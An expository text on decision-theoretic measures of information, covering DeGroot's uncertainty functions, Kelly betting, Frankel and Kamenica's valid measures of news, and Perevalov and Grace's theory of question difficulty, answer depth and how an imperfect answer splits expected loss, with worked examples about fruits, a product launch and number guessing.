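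In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, DeGroot (1962) allowed measures of uncertainty other than entropy. An uncertainty function U assigns a number to each set of probabilities, and the information in an experiment is the uncertainty of the prior minus the expected uncertainty of the posterior. DeGroot expected the choice of U to depend on how the experimenter would use the knowledge. If the acts and losses are known, the loss function determines U.

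For the launch, U is the EVPI at each probability p of success. It equals 100p up to p = 1/3 and 50(1 − p) above that, so it is 30 at the prior of 0.4. After test S, U averages 12.5, so the test is worth 30 − 12.5 = 17.5 in the launch decision. With entropy in place of U, the same calculation gives mutual information.

U must be concave, meaning that its curve never bends upward. The average posterior equals the prior, so concavity guarantees that an answer cannot increase uncertainty on average. Concavity also connects DeGroot's approach to Blackwell's because, as QuantEcon explains, P is at least as good as Q for every decision exactly when P leaves no more expected uncertainty than Q for every concave U. Entropy is only one of these functions, so comparing entropies checks one condition out of infinitely many.

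### The logarithmic bettor

Entropy is exactly the right measure when a bettor with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling of wealth equally, must divide all of their wealth between heads and tails on a fair coin. A winning stake pays back double. The best plan is to stake on each side a share equal to its probability. Without any information, that means half on each, and the bettor's wealth never changes.

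Now give the bettor the 90% reliable report from the first section. After "heads", they stake 0.9 on heads and 0.1 on tails, so their wealth is multiplied by 1.8 with probability 0.9 and by 0.2 with probability 0.1. The average gain in utility, using logarithms to base 2, is

0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53.

The mutual information between the report and the coin is about 0.53 bits. Over many such bets, the bettor's wealth grows by a factor of about 2^0.53, or 1.44, per bet, compared with a factor of 2 for an error-free report.

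The result doesn't depend on the coin being fair or on the odds. Suppose a stake on state s pays back o(s) times its amount if s occurs. Staking a share b(s) on each state gives an expected utility of

Σ p(s) log₂ b(s) + Σ p(s) log₂ o(s).

The first sum is largest when b(s) = p(s), and it then equals minus the entropy. The second sum doesn't depend on the stakes, and it has the same average with or without an answer because the posteriors average to the prior. The expected gain from an answer is therefore the expected fall in entropy, whatever the odds.

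Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, credit this foundation for entropy to a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly. They describe it as a decision about what probabilities to report, where the payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the true state. Reporting a probability of zero for the true state therefore gives an infinite loss. They point out that this is unavoidable, because no decision with finite payoffs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty. The loss from the launch is at most 50, so entropy cannot match its EVPI at every prior.

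### Which measures correspond to some decision?

Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the EVPI in some decision. Any concave function that is zero whenever the state is certain meets this condition.

Measures of how much a single piece of news contains are harder to get right. Frankel and Kamenica define the value of news that moves a decider from prior q to posterior p as the expected payoff of the best act under p minus that of the act chosen under q, both judged by p. A measure of news is valid if it equals this value in some decision. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

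- News that leaves the probabilities unchanged measures zero.
- No news measures less than zero.
- The expected total from two answers is the same in whichever order they arrive.

The distance that a probability moves fails the third condition. If someone learns the result of the fair coin toss and then hears the 90% report, the probability of heads moves by 0.5 and then not at all, for a total of 0.5. If the report comes first, the probability moves by 0.4, and learning the result then moves it by 0.1 with probability 0.9 or by 0.9 with probability 0.1. The expected total is 0.58, although the person ends up knowing the same thing. Squaring each movement solves the problem, because the expected total is then 0.25 in either order.

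The difference matters when a buyer pays for news according to how much information it contains. A consultant paid by distance would earn more by giving the 90% report first and the result later than by giving the result immediately. Frankel and Kamenica prove that among payment rules that never charge the seller and pay nothing when beliefs don't change, only the valid measures never reward such delay.

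The reduction in entropy also fails as a measure of a single piece of news. A "good" report from the careless clerk moves the probability of success from 0.4 to 0.5, which raises the entropy from 0.97 bits to 1. The valid measure related to entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(s) log₂ (p(s)/q(s)), where q is the distribution before the report and p is the distribution after it. For this report, it is about 0.03 bits. The two measures can differ for individual answers, but averaged over all the answers a source might give, both equal the mutual information.

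For two states, Frankel and Kamenica also show which decisions entropy weights most heavily. A choice between acting and not acting has a cutoff, the probability above which acting is better. For the launch, it is 1/3. They prove that information has the same value in any two-state decision as in some mixture of these simple choices. Entropy corresponds to a mixture of all possible cutoffs r, with weights proportional to 1/(r(1 − r)), so a cutoff of 0.01 gets about 25 times the weight of a cutoff of 0.5. Giving every cutoff the same weight produces a multiple of p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which corresponds to the squared movement in the coin example.

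Mutual information therefore suits someone who will face many different choices about the same uncertainty, including some where even a remote possibility should change what they do. For a company deciding on one launch, it mostly counts improvements at cutoffs that the company will never face. These points concern the value of information to the person who receives it, and Frankel and Kamenica note that a measure of the cost of obtaining information need not satisfy the same conditions.

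## What makes a question hard for a source, and how accurate will the answer be?

The calculations so far assumed that a source's reliability was known, such as the market test's 80%. But most sources are more reliable on some questions than on others. A wine taster may nearly always recognize the grape but rarely the vineyard. Anyone who can choose what to ask therefore needs to predict how accurate the answer will be, even for questions the source has never answered.

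Perevalov and Grace (2012), in *Towards the full information chain theory: question difficulty*, proposed a theory that makes such predictions. It gives each question a difficulty, which depends on the source, and each answer a depth, which is the part of the difficulty that the answer resolves. A source can supply only so much depth, so its answers become less accurate as the questions get harder. A companion paper, *Towards the full information chain theory: answer depth and source models*, covers answers and sources. (Each paper lists its own preprint number as the other's, so a reader who follows the reference arrives back at the same paper.)

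Perevalov and Grace wanted to extend information theory. Shannon studied how to transmit a message and could ignore what it was about. A decision maker also has to get the information from a source and use it, and the content matters at both stages.

### Questions as partitions

In this theory, a question is a partition, which divides the possible states into cells that do not overlap. Asking the question means asking which cell contains the true state. Perevalov and Grace give the example of eight equally likely fruits: green, yellow and red apples, green, yellow and red pears, and yellow and red peaches. "Which color is it?" divides them into a green cell with two fruits, a yellow cell with three and a red cell with three. "Is it green?" divides them into one cell with two fruits and another with six. The most detailed question puts each fruit in its own cell.

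The physicist Richard Cox defined a question by the set of statements that answer it. Knuth (2002), in *What is a Question?*, notes that this makes "Is it raining?" and "Is it not raining?" the same question, because the same statements answer both. Knuth also considers the theft of the tarts in *Alice in Wonderland*, with Alice, the Knave of Hearts, the Mad Hatter and the White Rabbit as suspects. Any answer to "Who stole the tarts?" also answers "Did Alice steal the tarts?", but "Alice didn't" answers only the second question, because it leaves three suspects. Questions can therefore be ordered from more to less detailed. Cox called a question vain if no true statement answers it, as with "Who stole the tarts?" when nobody stole them. A question defined by a partition of all the states can't be vain, because the true state always lies in one of the cells.

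In *Lattice Duality* and *Measuring Questions*, Knuth turned this ordering into a calculus of questions that includes a measure of how much a question asks for. Knuth assumed that each possible answer contributes an amount to this measure that depends only on the answer's probability. Together with some consistency requirements, this assumption limits the measure to combinations of Shannon's entropy and the logarithm of the number of possible answers. If very improbable answers must also contribute very little, only entropy remains.

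Perevalov and Grace dropped the assumption that a question's difficulty depends only on the probabilities of its cells. Two questions whose cells have the same probabilities can differ in difficulty for a source that knows more about some states than others.

### Six requirements for a measure of difficulty

Perevalov and Grace derived their measure from six postulates. Some of the postulates concern questions that cover only part of the states. The simplest of these questions have a single cell, such as "green". Nobody would ask such a question, but its difficulty represents how hard a full question is when the true state lies in that cell. For example, an instructor who holds up a green apple and asks for its color knows that the true state lies in the "green" cell, but the student doesn't.

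1. **Certainty.** A question has zero difficulty if one of its cells already has probability 1.
2. **Continuity.** Difficulty has no sudden jumps.
3. **Decomposition.** If a question's cells cover only part of the states, its difficulty is that of placing the state in the covered part plus that of finding the right cell within it. When the fruit is an apple, "Which type and color is it?" is as hard as recognizing an apple and then telling an apple's color.
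4. **Averaging.** The difficulty of a question is the average of the difficulties of its cells, weighted by their probabilities.
5. **Stages.** Within a region where difficulty depends only on probability, finding a small cell directly is as hard as first finding a larger cell that contains it and then narrowing the search.
6. **Rarity.** Within such a region, a less probable cell is harder.

These requirements leave only one possible formula. Take a region where difficulty depends only on probability, and let f(p) be the difficulty of a cell that makes up a share p of it. A smaller cell that makes up a share q of that cell has a share pq of the region, so the fifth postulate requires

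f(pq) = f(p) + f(q).

The only continuous, decreasing functions with this property are multiples of log 1/p. The multiple, u, is the source's difficulty weight in a region and can vary between regions. By the certainty postulate, the same formula holds when p is a share of all the states instead of the region.

A cell may spread over several regions. Cutting it along their boundaries and applying the third and fourth postulates gives it a difficulty of u(C) log 1/P(C), where u(C) is the average weight of the states in cell C. (One line of the published proof has a surplus factor of P(C) at this point, but the final formula is correct.) Averaging over the cells C₁, C₂ and so on then gives the difficulty of a full question:

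G = Σ u(C_j) P(C_j) log₂ 1/P(C_j).

Perevalov and Grace call the weight u the "pseudotemperature". When two regions merge, their probabilities add like volumes and their weights average like temperatures. In this analogy, G corresponds to heat energy.

Doubling u everywhere doubles the difficulty of every question, so the scale of u is arbitrary. A convenient scale makes the average of u over all the states equal to 1. With this scale, if every state is equally hard for a source, then u = 1 everywhere and G is the Shannon entropy of the cells.

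Entropy is the average of log₂ 1/P(C_j), the surprise of finding the state in cell j, weighted by the probabilities of the cells. On this scale, G is an average of the same surprises with weights u(C_j)P(C_j), which also add up to 1. It gives more weight to surprises in cells where the source is weak.

The formula is a weighted entropy that Belis and Guiaşu had already introduced to express how useful different events are, according to *On Weighted Residual and Past Entropies*. Suhov and Yasaei Sekeh (2014) define it for any nonnegative weights in *Simple inequalities for weighted entropies*. Perevalov and Grace added a derivation from properties of questions and used the weights to represent a source's ignorance instead of an event's usefulness.

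### How hard are questions about eight fruits?

In an example from Perevalov and Grace, the source recognizes green fruits easily but has trouble telling a yellow or red apple from a peach. They give green apples and green pears a weight of 1, yellow and red pears 1.5, and all other fruits 2. The average weight is 13/8, so rescaling to an average of 1 turns the three weights into 8/13, 12/13 and 16/13.

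| Question | Cell probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it green? | 1/4, 3/4 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Is it a peach? | 1/4, 3/4 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Which color is it? | 1/4, 3/8, 3/8 | 1.56 | 1.51 |
| Which type is it? | 1/4, 3/8, 3/8 | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| Exactly which fruit is it? | 1/8 each | 3 | 3 |

The questions about color and type have the same entropy, but type is slightly harder. Each has one cell with probability 1/4, which carries a surprise of 2 bits, and two with probability 3/8, which carry about 1.415 bits. For color, the rarest cell is green, with a weight of u(C)P(C) = 8/13 × 1/4 = 2/13. For type, it is peaches, with 16/13 × 1/4 = 4/13. The two difficulties are therefore

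color: 2/13 × 2 + 11/13 × 1.415 ≈ 1.51

type: 4/13 × 2 + 9/13 × 1.415 ≈ 1.60.

The effect is larger when one cell is much rarer than the rest. In another of their examples, the state is a point in a square, every point is equally likely, and u rises from zero in the bottom left corner to its highest value in the top right. Asking whether the point is in the top right quarter has a difficulty of 1.21. The difficulty is 0.42 for the bottom left quarter and 0.81 for the top left. All three questions have an entropy of 0.81. As these corner squares shrink, all three difficulties approach zero, but the bottom left's falls fast enough that the ratio of the top right's difficulty to it grows without limit.

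Knowing the answer to one question can make another easier. Color and type together identify the fruit, and asking for both has a difficulty of 3. Their separate difficulties add up to about 3.10, and the extra 0.10 is the overlap between the two questions. Knowing the color lowers the average difficulty of the type question from 1.60 to about 1.49.

An overlap can be negative when it is measured in difficulty, though never when it is measured in entropy. Suppose each of two neighboring towns has rain on half of all days, and they have the same weather on 80% of days. A forecaster has a weight of 0.5 on days when the towns agree and 3 on days when they differ. The question "Will it rain in the second town?" has a difficulty of 1. Once the decider knows the weather in the first town, the entropy of the question falls from 1 bit to 0.72, but its difficulty rises to 1.52 because most of the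 remaining surprise comes from days when the towns differ, which the forecaster finds hard.

### Which requirements are doubtful?

Perevalov and Grace are least sure of the averaging postulate, which gives a cell the same difficulty whatever the other cells are. For example, if the fruit is an apple, "Is it an apple?" must be as hard as "Which type is it?", even if there are dozens of types. They call this a strong assumption that may fail for real sources, especially human experts.

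They limit the stages postulate to regions of uniform difficulty because of cases like the domestic cat. Most people recognize a cat at once but might hesitate over its zoological class or order, so going through the classification would only make the question harder. The formula allows for this when the animal is a cat, since u can be low for cats and high for other mammals. But it never makes the species question easier than the class question on average over all the animals. The third and fourth postulates together imply that

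difficulty of a detailed question = difficulty of a coarser one + average difficulty of filling in the detail,

and the last term can't be negative.

A single weight for each state also limits how much two questions can differ in difficulty. The difficulty of the color question is an average of surprises of 1.415 and 2 bits, so it lies between those values whatever the weights are. The same is true of the type question, so neither can be more than about 1.4 times as hard as the other. These weights therefore can't describe a color-blind botanist, who would find the type easy and the color nearly impossible. If all the cells of a question are equally probable, the weights have no effect, because every surprise, and therefore the difficulty, is log₂ r, where r is the number of cells. For example, a question that splits the states into two equally probable halves has a difficulty of 1, whichever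 states are in each half.

Perevalov and Grace acknowledge that their postulates rule out sources that know much more about color than about type. They expect weaker postulates to allow such sources by describing each state's hardness with a tensor, which can take different values in different directions, instead of a single number. They leave the details to later work.

### What counts as an answer?

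Cox allowed an answer to give more information than the question asked for. By his definition, "It's red" is a good answer to "Is the apple green?" Perevalov and Grace require that an answer reveal no more than the question asked. "It's red" breaks this rule because it also distinguishes red from yellow, which is in the same "not green" cell. "It isn't green" and "It probably isn't green" are both acceptable.

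In terms of probabilities, an answer may shift probability between cells but must leave the relative probabilities within each cell unchanged. If P_k is the posterior after answer k, then

P_k = Σ_j p_kj P(· given C_j),

where p_kj is the probability that answer k gives to cell j. For a perfect answer, p_kj is 1 for the true cell and 0 for the rest. As with any correct use of Bayes' rule, the posteriors must average to the prior.

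The rule lets us attribute all of an answer's information to the question, but it also implies that the source misreports every state in a cell equally often. Suppose someone checking whether a fruit is green misreports yellow pears as green more often than red apples. Hearing "green" would then make a yellow pear more probable relative to a red apple, although both are in the "not green" cell. Such errors are common in practice, and we would expect them when u varies within a cell. The difficulty formula allows for this variation, but the definition of an answer does not allow error rates to vary with u within a cell.

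### Answer depth

Perevalov and Grace derived depth from a second set of six postulates, most of which mirror those for difficulty. An answer that changes no probabilities has zero depth. An answer that makes a single-cell question certain has a depth equal to that question's difficulty. The resulting depth of a particular answer k is

Y_k = Σ_j u(C_j) P_k(C_j) log₂ [P_k(C_j) / P(C_j)],

and the depth Y of the source's answer, before anyone knows what it will be, is the average of Y_k over the possible answers. If u is 1 everywhere, Y_k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, and Y is the mutual information between the answer and the true cell.

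Depth can never exceed difficulty. To see why, let v_k be the probability of answer k and split the logarithm in two:

Y = Σ_k v_k Σ_j u(C_j) P_k(C_j) log₂ P_k(C_j) + Σ_k v_k Σ_j u(C_j) P_k(C_j) log₂ 1/P(C_j).

Every logarithm in the first part is of a probability, so none is above zero. The second part equals G because the posteriors average to the prior. Therefore Y ≤ G. If every cell has a positive weight, Y equals G only when each posterior probability is 0 or 1, which means that the answer is perfect.

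A later paper in the series, *Towards the full information chain theory: expected loss and information relevance*, calls the gap G − Y the residual difficulty, which is how hard the question still is, on average, for someone who has heard the answer.

Difficulty is a concave function of the cells' probabilities and is zero when one cell is certain, so it can serve as an uncertainty function. Depth is the expected fall in that uncertainty, which makes it one of the measures that DeGroot's approach allows. So depth can't be negative, and adding noise to an answer can't increase its depth.

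The depth of a particular answer can be negative. Suppose an answer to "Is it green?" raises the probability of green from 0.25 to 0.30. The formula gives a depth of about −0.03, because probability has moved from a cell with a high weight to one with a low weight. Frankel and Kamenica's conditions for measuring a single piece of news rule out negative values, so only the average depth over all the possible answers is safe to use.

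### Quasi-perfect answers

An answer to a question with several cells can go wrong in many ways, and each would need its own number. Perevalov and Grace therefore concentrate on quasi-perfect answers, which need only one number, the noise share α. There is one possible answer for each cell, and the posterior after the answer that names cell k is

P_k = αP + (1 − α) P(· given C_k).

This is a mixture of the prior and the posterior from a perfect answer. The answer is perfect at α = 0 and carries no information at α = 1.

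A source of this kind behaves as if it knew the true cell with probability 1 − α and otherwise named a cell at random, choosing each with its prior probability. The random choice is sometimes right, so the chance of error is smaller than α. After the answer that names cell k, the probability that the state really is in cell k is αP(C_k) + 1 − α. The chance of error is what remains:

1 − αP(C_k) − (1 − α) = α(1 − P(C_k)).

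Perevalov and Grace often call the noise share α the "error probability", which overstates how often the source is wrong. The 90% reliable report on a fair coin has an α of 0.2 but only a 10% chance of error. If α is 0.2 for "Is it green?", the answer "green" is wrong 15% of the time and "not green" is wrong 5% of the time.

A quasi-perfect source makes its random choices according to the prior, so it names each cell exactly as often as that cell is true. The 80% market test isn't quasi-perfect, because it returns "good" 44% of the time although only 40% of products succeed. A quasi-perfect test of the launch with α = 1/3 would also detect 80% of successes, but it would detect about 87% of failures.

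The weights don't affect which cells the source gets wrong. In the example with α = 0.2, the source misreports 15% of green fruits and 5% of the others, even though green fruits are the easiest for it. The error rates depend only on α and the prior, so the weights affect accuracy only through the difficulty of the whole question, which helps determine α.

The depth of a quasi-perfect answer is

Y = Σ_k u(C_k) P(C_k) (1 − α + αP(C_k)) log₂ [(1 − α + αP(C_k)) / P(C_k)] + α log₂ α Σ_k u(C_k) P(C_k) (1 − P(C_k)).

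An answer's depth falls from the question's difficulty, G, to 0 as α rises from 0 to 1. With α = 0.2, the answer to "Is it green?" has a depth of about 0.35, out of a difficulty of 0.66. For "Is it a peach?", the depth is 0.50 out of 0.90. The two answers are equally accurate, but the one about peaches requires more from the source.

### Predicting accuracy from difficulty

Nothing in the postulates connects difficulty to how often a source is right. Perevalov and Grace make this connection with a separate hypothesis, that the depth of a source's answer depends only on the difficulty of the question:

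Y = h(G).

The function h is called a source model. If a source gives answers of different depth to two equally difficult questions, either the weights are wrong or one weight per state is not enough to describe the source.

They expect h to be continuous, never to fall as questions get harder, and to have an upper limit. That limit is the source's capacity, Y_s. They propose several models with these properties:

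- In the simple capacity model, the source answers perfectly up to its capacity and gives answers of depth Y_s to anything harder.
- In the linear model, the depth is bG until it reaches Y_s, where b is at most 1. With b below 1, the source makes mistakes even on easy questions.
- In the quadratic model, the depth follows a curve, bG + cG² with c negative, until it reaches Y_s.
- In the exponential model, the depth is Y_s(1 − e^(−θG)), which approaches the capacity but never quite reaches it. The parameter θ can be at most 1/Y_s, because otherwise the depth of some answers would exceed the difficulty of the question.

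The table compares these models for a source with a capacity of 0.5. The last three have the same initial slope, 0.8, so they give similar results for very easy questions.

| Model | Depth at G = 0.3 | G = 0.6 | G = 1.2 | G = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple capacity | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear (b = 0.8) | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic (b = 0.8, c = −0.32) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
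| Exponential (θ = 1.6) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The models disagree most about questions near the source's capacity. For very hard questions, they all predict roughly the same depth.

Given the depth, we can solve the formula for quasi-perfect answers numerically for α. Under the simple model, a source with a capacity of 0.5 and the weights from the fruit example would perform as follows.

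| Question | Noise share α | Average chance of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it green? | 0.08 | 3% |
| Is it a peach? | 0.20 | 7% |
| Which color is it? | 0.37 | 24% |
| Which type is it? | 0.39 | 26% |
| Exactly which fruit is it? | 0.61 | 54% |

All five answers have the same depth, but a harder question has more uncertainty to resolve, so the source makes more mistakes on it. When asked to name the exact fruit, it is still right 46% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess.

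A source with a capacity of 0.5 can supply more than 0.5 bits about states with low weights and less than 0.5 bits about states with high weights. This differs from the capacity of a communication channel in Shannon's theory, which limits how many bits can pass through the channel, whatever they are about.

The assumption that h never falls may also be wrong. A person asked an overly detailed question may give up or guess wildly, and so provide less depth than they would for a simpler one. Perevalov and Grace treat the shape of h as an experimental question.

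### Estimating a source's weights and capacity

Nobody can observe u or h directly, so Perevalov and Grace propose estimating them from the source's record, much as a teacher finds out what a student knows by asking sample questions.

1. Ask the source a set of sample questions, compare its answers with what turns out to be true, and estimate α for each question.
2. Divide the states into small regions and treat u as constant within each.
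3. Choose a source model, and find the values of u and the model's parameters that minimize

Σ_i |Y_i − h(G_i)| + λU.

Here G_i and Y_i are the difficulty of question i and the depth of its answer, both calculated from the trial values of u. U is the largest difference in u between neighboring regions, and λ determines how strongly the procedure favors a smooth u. For the simple and linear models, standard optimization software can find the best fit if the number of sample questions is moderate. The exponential model gives a strongly nonlinear problem that is harder to solve.

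The method can be used to compare sources. In one illustration, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each of five questions asks whether it lies above or below a cutoff. The first source has a lower α on four of the questions, for example 0.09 against 0.30 when the cutoff is 1/2. The second does better when the cutoff is 3/4, with 0.08 against 0.146. The estimated capacities are 0.74 for the first source and 0.39 for the second. To compare the sources' weights, Perevalov and Grace rescale each source's u so that both capacities equal 1. The second source then has lower weights than the first in part of the range, which shows where it is the better one to ask.

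They also tried the linear model on three sets of invented error rates for ten questions about a point in the unit square. The model fits the first set perfectly, with a capacity of 0.52 and b = 0.76. Two questions in that set have the same entropy but noise shares of 0.265 and 0.077, and the procedure accounts for the gap by giving them difficulties of 1.11 and 0.53, respectively.

In the second set, two questions that each divide the square into equal halves have noise shares of 0.189 and 0.230. No choice of u can reproduce this difference, since both questions must have a difficulty of 1, but the total misfit is only 0.07. In the third set, the same two questions have noise shares of 0.126 and 0.293, and the misfit is 1.51. Perevalov and Grace take this as a sign that the source may need a more elaborate model.

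The third fit has a more serious problem, because it assigns a higher difficulty to a question the source answers well than to one it answers badly. The two questions have the same entropy. The source answers the first with a noise share of 0.107 and the second with a noise share of 0.371, but their fitted difficulties are 1.75 and 0.42. This can happen because the calculated depth of an answer also depends on u, so raising the weights in some region makes a question look harder and its answer look deeper at the same time. A small misfit is therefore not enough to trust a fit. The questions labeled difficult should also be the ones the source gets wrong.

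Even with the right model, the results depend on uncertain estimates of α. Suppose a source gets 5 out of 50 answers wrong on a question with two equal halves. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. When u averages 1, error rates within one standard error of that estimate give depths from about 0.41 to 0.68. Telling apart noise shares as close as 0.189 and 0.230 with reasonable confidence would take about 1,800 answers to each question.

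Perevalov and Grace warn that the confidence intervals may be wide enough to "effectively invalidate precise estimation" of the shape of u. They suggest starting with a simple hypothesis, such as that u is constant or rises linearly, and testing it against the source's record. The hypothesis could also come from an expert's opinion about which regions are hard.

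## How much loss does an imperfect answer to a question remove?

The 80% market test removes 16 of the 30 in expected loss that the company faces in its launch decision. The other 14 remains only because the test is sometimes wrong, since a test that was always right would give the company all the information it needs. With many other questions, even a correct answer can leave some loss because the question is too coarse. For example, someone who learns a fruit's color may still not know which fruit it is.

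In their paper on expected loss, Perevalov and Grace separate these two effects by dividing the EVPI into three parts: the loss that the actual answer removes, the further loss that a perfect answer to the same question would have removed, and the loss that would remain even then. They attribute the second part to the answer's imperfection.

### Guessing a number

In the simplest example, a number lies between 0 and a, with every value equally likely. (Here a is the length of the range, not an act.) The decider guesses the number and loses the square of the error, so being off by 3 means a loss of 9.

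For any guess x,

expected squared error = variance + (x − mean)².

The best guess is therefore the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. With no information, the decider guesses a/2. The EVPI is a²/12, the variance of a uniform distribution over a range of length a.

Now suppose the decider asks which half of the range contains the number. After a perfect answer, the best guess is the middle of that half, a/4 or 3a/4. Halving the range divides the variance by four, so the expected loss falls to a²/48, a reduction equal to 75% of the EVPI.

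A quasi-perfect answer with a noise share α of 0.2 gives the correct half 90% of the time. After "lower half", the mean is 0.9 × 0.25a + 0.1 × 0.75a = 0.3a, so the decider guesses 0.3a. (After "upper half", the best guess is 0.7a. The published formula gives 0.3a because it measures from the right-hand end.) Keeping the old guess of 0.5a would add (0.5a − 0.3a)² = 0.04a² to the expected loss. The answer removes this extra loss, which is 48% of the EVPI.

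Someone who knew the half for certain would guess 0.25a or 0.75a. With probability 0.9, the guess of 0.3a is 0.05a away from the right one of these, and with probability 0.1 it is 0.45a away. The price of imperfection is therefore

0.9 × (0.05a)² + 0.1 × (0.45a)² = 0.0225a²,

or 27% of the EVPI. An answer that is wrong one time in ten thus loses more than a third of what a perfect answer would have removed. Nine-tenths of the price comes from the cases in which the answer is wrong. The rest comes from hedging, since 0.25a would have been a better guess whenever the answer is right. The hedge is still worthwhile, because a decider who took the answer at face value would raise the price to 30%.

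The remaining 25% is due to the coarseness of the question. The full split is

a²/12 = 0.04a² + 0.0225a² + a²/48.

These figures assume that the decider makes the best guess each time. Perevalov and Grace also consider someone who gets a perfect answer but guesses 0 for the lower half and a for the upper half. That person's expected loss is a²/12, the same as without asking.

### Why the split works for any decision

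Let x₀ be the best act under the prior, x_k the best act after answer k, and z_j the best act for someone who knows that the true state is in cell C_j. As before, L(x, s) is the loss of act x in state s, P_k is the posterior after answer k, and v_k is the probability of that answer. The expected losses are

- with no answer: L₀ = Σ_s P(s) L(x₀, s)
- with the actual answer: L₁ = Σ_k v_k Σ_s P_k(s) L(x_k, s)
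- with a perfect answer: L₂ = Σ_j P(C_j) Σ_s P(s given C_j) L(z_j, s).

L₀ is the EVPI, so

EVPI = (L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + L₂.

This equation is true of any three numbers. The split is useful because none of its parts can be negative.

For the first part, recall that the posteriors average to the prior. The expected loss of the old act x₀ is therefore the same whether we calculate it from the prior or average it over the posteriors, which gives

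L₀ − L₁ = Σ_k v_k Σ_s P_k(s) [L(x₀, s) − L(x_k, s)].

For each answer, the inner sum is the expected extra loss from keeping the old act after the probabilities have changed. It can't be negative, because x_k is the best act under the new probabilities. The whole expression is the ordinary EVII.

The second part, the price of imperfection, is

L₁ − L₂ = Σ_k v_k Σ_j P_k(C_j) Σ_s P(s given C_j) [L(x_k, s) − L(z_j, s)].

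This step relies on Perevalov and Grace's rule that an answer must leave the relative probabilities within each cell unchanged. Under that rule, z_j remains the best act for cell C_j whatever the answer, so x_k can't do better there on average. Without the rule, the extra expected loss from an imperfect answer could be negative. For example, a perfect answer to "which half?" leaves a loss of a²/48, while a source that responds with the exact number leaves none, so the extra loss would be −25% of the EVPI.

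The third part, L₂, is an average of losses, and no loss is below zero.

Gottwald and Braun (2024) prove a more general result in *On the Structure of Information*. They consider a chain of states of knowledge, such as no information, then an answer, then the full truth. For any loss function, the total fall in expected loss along the chain is the sum of the falls at each step. The three-part split is a chain with three steps.

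### What was a particular answer worth?

In the formula for the first part, the value of each answer is the extra expected loss from keeping the old act after hearing that answer. Frankel and Kamenica define the value of a piece of news the same way, and interpret it as the most the decider could have paid for the news without regretting the purchase afterwards. In the number-guessing example, this value is the square of the distance the mean moves.

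We could instead credit each answer with the fall in expected loss that it causes. The two methods agree on average but may disagree about a particular answer. Suppose the market test for the launch is right only 60% of the time. A "bad" report lowers the probability of success from 0.40 to about 0.31, and launching would then return −3.8 on average. Canceling saves the company 3.8, which is the report's value by the first method. But the expected loss of the company's best act rises from 30 to 30.8, so the second method values the report at −0.8.

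A "good" report is worth nothing by the first method, because it leaves the decision unchanged. It is worth 5 by the second, because the company can launch with more confidence. Averaged over the two reports, the test is worth 2 by both methods. *Changes in Utility as Information* notes more generally that the observed change in utility can be negative, since an observation often leaves someone more uncertain than before.

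### The matching split of difficulty

Perevalov and Grace divide difficulty in the same way. They start with the most detailed question possible, which asks for the exact state. Its difficulty is the sum of

- the depth of the actual answer
- the residual difficulty, which a perfect answer to the same question would also have resolved
- the unasked difficulty, which is how hard it would be, on average, to find the exact state for someone who already knew the true cell.

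(Their printed equation includes the residual difficulty twice, but it should count only once.)

In the fruit example, where naming the exact fruit has a difficulty of 3, a source with a capacity of 0.5 answers the color question with a depth of 0.50. The residual difficulty is 1.01 and the unasked difficulty is 1.49.

Each part of the difficulty corresponds to a part of the EVPI. Depth corresponds to the loss that the answer removes, residual difficulty to the loss that remains because the answer is imperfect, and unasked difficulty to the loss that remains because the question is coarse. Perevalov and Grace call this a duality between the source and the decision.

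The split of difficulty requires a most detailed question, which doesn't exist for a number that can take any value in a range. Asking which piece of the range contains the number gets harder without limit as the pieces get smaller, but the EVPI stays at a²/12. Gottwald and Braun likewise note that the entropy of a continuous quantity can be infinite. To compare the two splits, suppose the number can take only 1,024 evenly spaced values. Finding the exact value then has a difficulty of 10, and the split of the loss is almost the same as before. The table shows both splits for "which half?" with α = 0.2.

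| Part | Difficulty | Share of total difficulty | Share of EVPI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dealt with by the actual answer | 0.53 | 5% | 48% |
| Left because the answer is imperfect | 0.47 | 5% | 27% |
| Left because the question is coarse | 9 | 90% | 25% |

The answer resolves only about 5% of the difficulty but removes almost half of the loss. Allowing 2,048 values instead of 1,024 would add 1 to the unasked difficulty but barely change the shares of the loss. Most of the difficulty comes from distinguishing between nearby values, which hardly matters when the penalty is the squared error.

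### Equal depth, unequal value

Perevalov and Grace compare "which half?" with a question that divides the range into two cells, one containing the first and third quarters and the other containing the second and fourth. Each cell has a probability of 1/2, so this question also has a difficulty of 1, whatever the source's weights. But learning the cell moves the best guess only from 0.5a to 0.375a or 0.625a. A perfect answer removes a²/64 of the expected loss and leaves 13a²/192, which is 81% of the EVPI.

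With α = 0.2, answers to the two questions have the same depth, 0.53, but the answer to "which half?" removes 48% of the EVPI and the answer about alternating quarters removes 12%.

The gap can be even wider. Suppose the decider asks whether the number is in the middle half of the range, between a/4 and 3a/4. This question also has a difficulty of 1, but the mean is a/2 whether the answer is yes or no, so even a perfect answer leaves the best guess unchanged and removes no loss.

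The correspondence between difficulty and loss therefore doesn't let us convert one into the other. The two correspond because both measure uncertainty in the way DeGroot described. When there are finitely many states, the difficulty of finding the exact one is one of the measures that Frankel and Kamenica call valid, so it is the EVPI of some decision. If every state is equally hard for the source, this difficulty is the EVPI of the logarithmic bettor. So the three-part split of difficulty is also a split of EVPI, but for a different decision. We could set out the same correspondence between the launch and any other decision that depends on whether the product succeeds, even if the two had nothing else in common.

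If one question divides the cells of another into smaller cells, the correspondence guarantees that the finer question is at least as difficult and that a perfect answer to it leaves at most as much loss as a perfect answer to the coarser one. Neither "Which half?" nor the question about alternating quarters divides the other's cells in this way, so we can't tell from their difficulties which is more useful.

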